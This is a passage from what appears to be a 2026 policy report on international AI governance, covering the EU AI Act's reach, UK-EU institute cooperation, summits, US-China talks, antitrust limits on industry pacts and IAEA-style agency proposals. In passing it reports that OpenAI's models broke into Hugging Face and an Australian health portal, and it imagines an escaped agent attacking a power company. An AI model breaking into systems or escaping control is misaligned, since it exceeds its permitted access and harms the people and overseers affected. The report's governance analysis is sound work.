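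2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

companies outside the EU, or about 3% of the sample. Many of them presumably sell in Europe and have to comply anyway.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found even less evidence that the Act has had a Brussels effect. Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act in its privacy documents, while developers in general still used the GDPR's terms. This is only weak evidence against a Brussels effect, since developers wouldn't normally describe tests for biological weapons in a privacy policy.

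Some companies have instead treated Europe as a separate market. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services or making separate versions for Europe. Meta withheld a Llama model from the EU in 2024, though over data protection rather than AI law. No frontier developer seems to have trained a separate European model to comply with the AI Act.

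Few states have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru as the clearest imitator. It says South Korea's law borrows the EU's language about risk but leaves out its heavy checks before a product goes on sale. Brazil's bill, which also resembles the Act, was still in committee in July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but as a member of the European Economic Area it routinely adopts EU market rules.

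Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to copy the EU. So far the opposite looks closer to the truth. China still has no general AI statute, while California, New York and Illinois have laws that share much with the EU's Code. But CSIS attributes the similarity to shared experts and companies rather than to EU influence, and points out that the American states took their usual compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 order, which EU negotiators also used as a benchmark. New York borrowed most clearly from California.

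Having more countries copy the EU's rules would not always be an improvement. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites critics who say these rules may suit developing countries badly, because their economies, social norms and capacity for enforcement differ. A poorer state could easily copy Article 55, but it would struggle to find people able to check a developer's tests, since even the AI Office has few such people.

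### Remedies short of a single rulebook

Governments can reduce the problems caused by different rules without making the rules identical, for example by agreeing on technical standards. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and customers in any country can recognise it. But the standard covers the company's procedures, so a certificate doesn't show that a particular model is safe. A more useful standard for frontier models would specify how to test whether a model can help someone grow a virus and how to report the result. Researchers are still working out how to run such tests reliably.

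Countries could agree on a common format for incident reports more easily than on identical reporting rules. Each country could keep its own deadlines and decide which incidents to cover, but developers would give the same basic facts everywhere: which model was involved, what it did, who was harmed and what the developer has changed. Officials could then compare reports and notice when two companies' models fail in the same way.

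Governments can also test models together, as AISI has done with its counterparts in the United States, Japan and Singapore. Joint testing saves scarce staff time and shows whether two teams get the same result from the same model.

Mutual recognition goes further, because one government accepts another's tests or approvals as its own. The EU could accept a British finding that a model can break into a well-defended network and still decide for itself whether to allow that model on its market, but it would give up that decision if it accepted British approvals.

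Either arrangement brings back forum shopping if the standards differ, because a developer would take its model to the most lenient tester. Governments therefore need to agree on methods first. Recognition can also be one-sided. Britain accepts the EU's CE mark on many products, but the EU doesn't accept British product assessments.

### AISI and the AI Office

The UK and the EU are obvious candidates for this kind of cooperation because AISI and the AI Office examine many of the same models. In *Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) sorted the two bodies' tasks into four levels.

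| Level | What the two bodies do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Work on one problem together | Test models after release; prepare shared positions on technical standards |
| Coordination | Adapt their work so that the results fit together | Agree who tests which models and how to report the results |
| Communication | Tell each other what they know | Pass on reports of incidents |
| Separation | Work alone | Run tests that depend on state secrets or companies' confidential information |

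The brief recommends working separately where information is sensitive, where the burdens of joint work outweigh its benefits, or where the two governments have different goals. This is sensible, but it leaves some of the most important work outside the partnership. For example, testing an unreleased model's ability to help make weapons involves state secrets and confidential company information.

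The different powers of AISI and the EU's AI Office make cooperation harder, because developers may stop giving AISI access to unreleased models if its findings could reach an office that can fine them. AISI could avoid this by sharing its methods but not its results. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AISI's tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks could help both the AI Office and developers who need to show that they comply with the AI Act.

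The law also makes it harder to share information. The AI Act provides for sharing confidential information with foreign regulators, but AISI is not a regulator, so the Commission might need a different legal basis to send it a developer's safety report.

The two bodies cooperate mostly through multilateral efforts. Both have taken part in an international network of AI institutes and contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. In March 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that the two start by signing a memorandum of understanding, but neither seems to have announced one since.

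At that time AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, so Thurnherr and colleagues thought joint testing should wait until the Office had a technical unit. The Office now has one, and the two bodies could begin with models already on sale, which they can study without asking a developer for early access.

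## Why is there no common international regime?

Governments have set up several international forums on AI since 2023, but none can make binding rules for frontier developers. The largest obstacle is that the United States, home to most of those developers, rejects any global regulator. Even if it accepted one, its rivalry with China, disagreement about which risks matter, and the slow pace of treaty-making would still be obstacles.

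### What exists

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at the first; more than 80 countries backed the latest declaration | Collects declarations from governments and promises from companies | None |
| Network of AI institutes, since 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Runs joint tests and compares methods | None |
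| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | States in and beyond Europe, and the EU | Sets duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on those that ratify it, once five have done so |
| UN scientific panel, since 2026 | 40 experts | Reports on the evidence | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, since 2026 | All UN members | Holds a yearly meeting | None |

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to study the risks with the other signatories. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies said they would define the level at which risks become intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. One of the 16 was China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The Chinese government attended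 but did not sign the ministers' statement.

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration of February 2025 on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the UK refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little on national security.

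A year later in New Delhi, all three governments backed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. During the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was evidently mild enough for the US to support despite this view.

The institute network grew out of the Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members include AISI, the EU's AI Office and the American testing body, but no Chinese institute. In their first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1, the members found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. Governments would need to solve that problem before relying on each other's findings. The network has no power over developers, and in late 2025 its members dropped the word "safety" from its name.

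The only treaty on the list comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the United States all signed on the first day. A signature only signals an intention to join. The convention takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and none had done so by autumn 2025.

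Even once in force, the convention would require little of frontier developers. It applies fully to public authorities, but each state can choose whether to apply the same duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". States need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. It sets no compute threshold and requires no particular tests.

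The UN General Assembly created its two AI bodies in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence but does not recommend particular laws. It published a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the panel's report gave evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions.

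At the same meeting António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced a pledge on child safety, a fund for AI, a network to help countries build expertise, and a scheme to publish AI's environmental impact. All four may be useful, but none would require a developer to test a frontier model or report an accident. Hickok and colleagues see the panel and the Dialogue as signs of growing international agreement on an approach to AI based on human rights. Their organisation proposed such a panel to the UN in 2023, so they have a stake in its success.

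### Rivalry between the United States and China

American and Chinese leaders might each prefer that both countries slow down rather than race. But each would probably do worst by slowing down alone, and neither can easily check what the other is doing in its data centres. The United States leads by seven months on average, so it has something to lose from a pause, and China would gain from a pause that only Americans observed.

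This fear shapes proposals from companies too. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that democracies cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and exclude China (PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), citing a CNBC source). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for a US-led coalition. Canada liked the idea, but The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* pointed out that Washington's readiness to act alone could undermine it. Five days before Amodei's proposal, the US government had cut off its allies' access to two Anthropic models.

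Rivals can still make agreements that serve them both, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) treats this agreement as evidence of a shared interest in hard limits.

The two governments went a little further when Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments announcing a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must remain involved in major military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work,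 and that Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

Turobov (2025) examined 71 official G20 documents on AI from 2016 to 2024 and found that none used the language of a race or of competition between powers, which is another reason to doubt that rivalry rules out cooperation. This is weak evidence, because every G20 member has to approve such texts and diplomats would remove any mention of rivalry. The incident channel between the US and China is better evidence that rivals can cooperate. If an escaped agent attacked a Chinese power company, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. However, the channel would not stop developers from building the agent. On 2 October, a week after the two governments announced the channel, Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump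 rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### American opposition to the UN

The American objection to UN oversight is broader than distrust of China. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the scientific panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to treat AI as an opportunity and not primarily as something to restrict (Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle a technology he called bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)).

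Trump's position leaves the United States fairly isolated. The day before his speech, about 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for a global oversight body for AI (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were also on their way to the UN to ask for oversight, according to Roytburg (2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Gold (2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*) points out that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

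Other countries can't simply go ahead without the United States, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the US government has the most control over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They could still set conditions for selling models in their own markets, as the EU already does, and they would have more leverage together than separately.

American policy has also changed before. President Biden's government signed the Bletchley declaration and the Council of Europe convention. The Trump administration mainly objects to a global regulator, and it has accepted some narrower arrangements. In September 2026 the G20's innovation ministers, meeting in North Carolina, called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies while leaving room for international discussions. The United States led the drafting, so the text is a fair guide to how much cooperation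 the administration will accept.

### China's organisation

The Chinese government says it supports oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in China. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to Trump, presents the organisation as a bid for influence over developing countries, and the September G20 statement as the start of an American response.

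A second organisation could make a common regime harder to reach if countries split into two camps with different standards. It would also make forum shopping easier for both powers. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) already saw a widening divide between the two powers at that summer's AI summits.

So far, though, the Shanghai organisation looks more like a result of the division than a cause. A government can join it and still take part in the UN's Dialogue. Many developing countries want affordable models and technical help, which Chinese companies can supply. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. An organisation built around that offer may have little interest in limiting the release of open weights, one of the issues a common safety regime would most need to discuss.

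### Which risks?

Governments that agree AI needs rules often have different dangers in mind. AISI worries about AI that builds more capable AI without human involvement. The UN panel's preliminary report emphasized human rights and democracy. According to Breese, British legislators are torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harms.

Poorer countries also worry that putting safety first will delay their use of AI and the growth it could bring. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* describes this belief as widespread and traces how successive summits have reinforced it. The article disputes it. Safety work can help adoption, since a hospital is unlikely to keep using a model it can't rely on. This argument is convincing for faults that users experience directly, but less so for biological weapons, because a safeguard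 against them makes a model somewhat less convenient for a hospital in Nairobi and benefits it no more than other hospitals.

The Trump administration prefers to regulate harms that have already happened. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that all G20 members backed principles that favour existing regulators and focus on demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms. Waiting for proof is reasonable when a government can repair the damage afterwards, but it is a poor rule for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

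The events of 2026 have narrowed this disagreement more than the speeches suggest. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health portal, so the escape of an AI agent is now a demonstrated harm. A duty to report such incidents would meet the G20's test. It would also help governments that care mostly about present harms, because the same reporting system could cover both chatbots that encourage self-harm and agents that attack networks.

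### Exemptions for national security

States usually keep control of their own defence when they make rules for a technology. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and the UN resolution all exclude military uses in some form. Military and civilian uses are harder to separate for frontier models than for most products, because a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's. A government that relies on such a model for spying won't want foreign inspectors to learn how well it works.

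The same problem affects cooperation between allies. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham used his first UN speech, in September 2026, to call for global rules and to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States. Through that partnership, the two governments may learn the very things other countries would most like to know.

An agreement could still cover a great deal without touching military secrets. Developers sell nearly the same models to the public as to governments, and states could regulate the public versions, as the EU has done. The larger gap would be models that a laboratory builds only for a defence ministry. For those models, states would have to rely on direct promises to each other, such as the one Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen.

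### Builders and users

Most countries use frontier models without building any, and many have had no part in writing the rules. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

The two groups also want different things. The United States and its developers want control over who gets the most powerful models, and Amodei's proposal to the G7 included "structured access" to them. Countries without a frontier developer want access, computing power and a say. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to give poorer countries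 a basic level of computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

The users have some bargaining power if they act together. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe argued at the New Delhi summit that middle powers and developing countries could combine their resources and market influence to shape AI safety. The EU's experience supports this, since its 27 countries bargain with developers as one market. But the EU already had a common market, a court and an executive when it wrote the AI Act. Twenty countries that sign a joint statement have none of these, and a developer could offer each country early access or a new data centre if it drops its demands.

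### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, give some idea of how long states take to negotiate about AI. Members of a UN arms convention decided in 2013 to discuss these weapons, but only agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin developing international rules.

According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Three days after the decision, Guterres was still asking states to open negotiations on a binding treaty.

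If the experts finish on time, states will have a draft 15 years after they began, and ratification would take more time after that. At the recent pace, at least six different models would probably lead Epoch AI's capability index during the two years of drafting alone.

An agreement on frontier safety need not take as long. The arms convention works by consensus, so a single member can block progress, and the armed forces of several members want the weapons. States have moved much faster after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by that September states had adopted a convention requiring them to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It came into force the next month. The convention covered only the sharing of information, not how governments ran their reactors. A similar duty to report escaped AI agents would probably be the quickest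 to agree, while limits on what developers may train would take much longer.

### Why companies can't fill the gap

A few companies build nearly all the leading models, but competition law makes it risky for them to agree on safety limits themselves before governments do. On 18 September 2026, AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the United States, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

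American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. If four laboratories promised each other not to train any model above a certain size for a year, their customers would have to wait for better products, and none of the four could win business by releasing one first. A court might treat the promise much like an agreement among oil companies to pump less oil. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

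Good intentions are not a reliable defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry could not replace that policy because it thought competition was dangerous. The EU treaties likewise prohibit agreements that limit "technical development", though they allow an exception if consumers share in the benefits.

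The subscribers may well lose, because they have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are not enough by themselves. American law also largely protects companies that jointly ask the government to act, which is most of what these executives did in September. But the case can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because lawyers will be more careful about what rival laboratories say to each other.

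Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, whereas Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question that November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to make clear that companies may share information about a dangerous fault, but they would be less likely to use it to approve a joint pause.

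Companies have so far avoided most of the difficulty by making parallel promises. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limits and decides when it has reached them. In the autumn of 2026, executives of six American companies signed another voluntary accord with Trump, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. It adds that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. If only willing companies joined a pact, such firms and most Chinese developers would be free to take their customers. Legislation avoids both problems, because it covers unwilling companies and obeying it doesn't involve an agreement between rivals.

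### Plans for 2027

On 23 November 2026, at the Barbados summit, Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common minimum standards for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

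His request is not binding, and his successor will have to pursue it because he leaves office at the end of December. The United States has a veto in the Security Council but not in the General Assembly, which can only recommend rules to states.

Burnham is seeking agreement in a smaller group, the G20. Britain takes over its presidency after the leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026, and he wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the following year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four principles he gave MPs on 30 November as the basis for the compact. According to the same document, AISI will publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham is offering the institute's expertise to other countries. Ministers will give their full G20 priorities only after the summit, according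 to a written answer to Parliament on 27 November.

The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and the EU. Politico's analysis, relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, compares Burnham's plan to Gordon Brown's use of the G20 presidency in 2009 to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up that year, has no legal powers, but its members turned many of the standards it coordinated into national law. A body for frontier AI could work the same way, and would be easier to agree on than an inspection agency. But conditions were more favourable in 2009, because the banks had already failed and the American government wanted stronger rules.

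The G20 normally acts by consensus, so the United States could block the compact or reduce it to general principles. In November 2025, however, leaders in Johannesburg adopted a declaration that covered AI even though the United States did not take part, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* recounts. Burnham could attempt the same, but an agreement on frontier models would be much less useful without the country that builds most of them. He has been careful to present his principles in terms Trump might accept. He told the MPs that the principles were the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", and credited the word "guardrails" to Trump, according to the transcript that Byrne published.

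The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a convention on AI safety, which would be firmer than a compact based on political promises because it would bind the states that ratified it. When the committee published its report in November, it also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention during 2027. A complete treaty by the end of that year seems unlikely, because the Council of Europe took about two years to negotiate its convention among mostly friendly governments, and the result had wide exemptions. Britain could more realistically get a compact in 2027, with a commitment to negotiate a treaty on incident reports afterwards.

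### Where the EU and the UK act together

The EU and the UK cooperate most easily on science and general commitments. Both signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the Council of Europe convention, and both belong to the institute network. The EU has its own G20 seat, so Burnham needs its agreement as well as that of France, Germany and Italy.

The EU signed the Paris declaration, but the UK did not. They also deal with the United States differently. The British government is building a defence partnership with the Americans and depends on their goodwill for AISI's access to new models, while the European Commission is preparing possible investigations of two American companies.

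The most important difference between the EU and Britain is the order in which they act. The EU passed its law first and can now offer its rules to others. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could spare British firms from rules that a later agreement makes obsolete. But it puts British negotiators in the awkward position of asking other governments to support rapid incident reports and independent checks that British law does not yet require of any developer. The Commission could help by proposing the EU Code's reporting deadlines as a common standard, since several leading American developers have already accepted them.

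## What would an "IAEA for AI" do?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. People who want "an IAEA for AI" can mean at least four bodies: one that reports on the science, one that sets safety standards, one that inspects developers or data centres, and one that decides who may train a large model. The IAEA sets standards and inspects, but it can't license a reactor, shut one down, or punish a country that cheats.

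### Promotion and control

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in a speech to the UN in December 1953. More countries were learning to use nuclear technology, and he wanted the nuclear powers to share material for peaceful uses under supervision. Governments agreed on the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957.

The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and to make sure, so far as it can, that its help doesn't serve a military purpose. A country that wants a research reactor can ask the agency for fuel, equipment and advice. In return, the country promises not to use them for military ends and accepts safeguards, which are the agency's accounting, monitoring and inspections.

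Under the IAEA's Statute, safeguards cover only projects that the agency supports and activities for which states request them, so joining the agency doesn't by itself open a country to inspectors. Where safeguards apply, inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material, and they can question anyone who works with it. The host country's officials may accompany inspectors but may not delay them.

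A Board of Governors from 35 member states runs the IAEA. Its statute reserves some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, but the Board takes most decisions by simple majority, and no member has a veto.

### The treaty behind the inspections

Most countries have to accept inspections because of a later agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. The treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the UK, France and China) keep their weapons, though they promise to pursue disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires it to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Each of these countries signs its own safeguards agreement with the agency.

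The five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty have no such obligation, but they voluntarily let the agency inspect some civilian sites. Four other countries have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

An AI treaty that copied this division would do little good, because exempting the countries already ahead would mean exempting the United States and China. Most of the AI proposals therefore apply to the leading countries as well as the rest.

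### Counting plutonium

Under IAEA safeguards, a state first declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, then keeps accounts for each facility and sends the agency regular reports. Inspectors compare the reports with each facility's own records, then weigh containers and take samples. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

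The basic sum resembles a shopkeeper's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 140 kg left. If inspectors measure 137 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Nobody can measure plutonium perfectly, so a small gap is normal, and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the 3 kg.

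The agency decides which gaps matter most using a benchmark called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. At 90% enrichment, a significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium in total.

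The missing 3 kg is well under half a significant quantity. A large reprocessing plant is harder to check. If it handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone can't rule out a theft on that scale, which is one reason the agency also needs cameras and seals.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The agency has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

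### What the accounts missed in Iraq

For its first decades, the agency mainly checked what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a secret weapons programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre where the agency had regularly inspected the declared buildings but not the others.

In 1997 the Board approved a model text for an Additional Protocol to each country's safeguards agreement. A state that accepts the Protocol has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can usually visit other locations with 24 hours' notice, or another building at a site they are already inspecting with as little as two hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, because tiny particles can show that somebody has enriched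 uranium nearby.

The NPT doesn't require states to accept the Protocol's extra inspections, though roughly 140 have done so.

### What the agency can do to a state that cheats

If inspectors find that a state has broken its agreement, they report to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board tells the state to correct the violation and reports the violation to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

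The agency has only mild penalties of its own. It can stop its assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment that it supplied, and suspend a persistent offender's rights as a member. These penalties would not deter a government that wanted a nuclear weapon more than the agency's help with reactors. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions on a country or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

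Reporting a country to the Security Council may achieve little, as North Korea's case shows. In 1993, after samples and satellite images suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, the agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Council, which urged it to comply. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

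Iran's case went further. The Board reported it to the Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Most of them ended after Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, a decision in which the agency had no say. Safeguards give other governments evidence and, with luck, time, but those governments have to decide how to respond.

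### Reports and standards

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), is the broadest survey of what an AI agency might do. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper describes four possible institutions, only one of which has much in common with the IAEA's inspectorate.

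| Institution | What it would do | Existing parallel | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks | The UN's climate science panel | Little settled science, and political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps check compliance | The IAEA and the civil aviation organisation | Standards go out of date, and states need a reason to join |
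| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it | Gavi, which funds vaccines | The most useful models may also be dangerous |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers models and computing power for safety work | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Companies may not share their models, and the project would draw staff from them |

A scientific commission would be the easiest to agree on, since it needs no inspectors and imposes no duties. The UN's 40-member panel already does much of this job. Ho and colleagues point out that the UN's climate scientists have far more research to work with than an AI panel would. The climate scientists' recent assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Ho and colleagues also suggest that smaller, less formal panels might keep up better with AI, which makes sense when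 a model leads the field for only a few months.

The governance organisation could check compliance in three ways. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could examine each country's laws and how well officials enforce them, as aviation and maritime bodies do. Or it could inspect large data centres, which comes closest to nuclear safeguards. Ho and colleagues don't choose between these options, but warn that states will find it harder to agree on more intrusive checks. Some states may fear that others will cheat in secret, or that inspectors will take sensitive information back to their own countries.

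The Collaborative would mirror the IAEA's other task, promotion. Its members could offer a country access to advanced models if it accepted oversight, much as the IAEA offers nuclear assistance to states that accept safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines both tasks in a single International AI Agency, which would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of frontier AI. It treats the agency and "an NPT for AI" as separate institutions, just as the IAEA and the NPT are separate.

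The IAEA can ask for the return of uranium it has supplied, but an AI agency could not recall a model's weights once it had shared them. Access through an API would therefore be a better reward for good behaviour than the weights themselves.

An agency does not need to start with all its powers. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an organisation that would begin as a forum for debate and take on regulation later, if states supported it. The IAEA also developed in stages. It had existed for nearly 13 years before the NPT made safeguards compulsory for most countries, and for 40 years before the Additional Protocol.

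### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops the option of checking countries' laws into a full proposal. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would decide whether each country's regulation meets an agreed standard. It would certify jurisdictions (places with their own laws), not companies or models.

Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines, and other governments can keep out aircraft from countries with poor supervision. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* names aviation and shipping as models.

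Suppose the standard required outside testing of every model above some level of training compute. The IAIO would check whether, for example, Singapore had such a law and whether its regulator enforced it. If Singapore failed the check, countries that had adopted the scheme would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included Singaporean AI. They could also refuse to sell Singapore specialised chips. A country might have to apply both restrictions to uncertified countries before it could get a certificate.

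The design avoids two of the IAEA's weaknesses. The penalty doesn't depend on the Security Council, because each government controls its own imports. It also applies to countries that never join, since they lose the same trade as members that fail. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, shows that this kind of pressure can work. Ho and colleagues note that many countries that are not full members follow its standards because they think doing so is in their interest.

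AI is much harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, though. A German car could contain software that an engineer wrote with help from a model trained in an uncertified country, and a customs officer would have no way to tell. Exporters would have to keep records of every model they and their suppliers had used.

The other problem is that certified countries would have little leverage over the United States, where most frontier developers are based. They could shut out a small state's AI at little economic cost. But if the United States stayed outside the scheme, they would have to give up American models and a large share of the goods and software that American companies make with them, which few governments would do. The scheme would therefore work best against small countries that attract developers with lax laws.

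Like the AI Act, the proposal also leaves out military AI.

### Inspecting the developers

The best-known use of the comparison is in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led the developer. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence.

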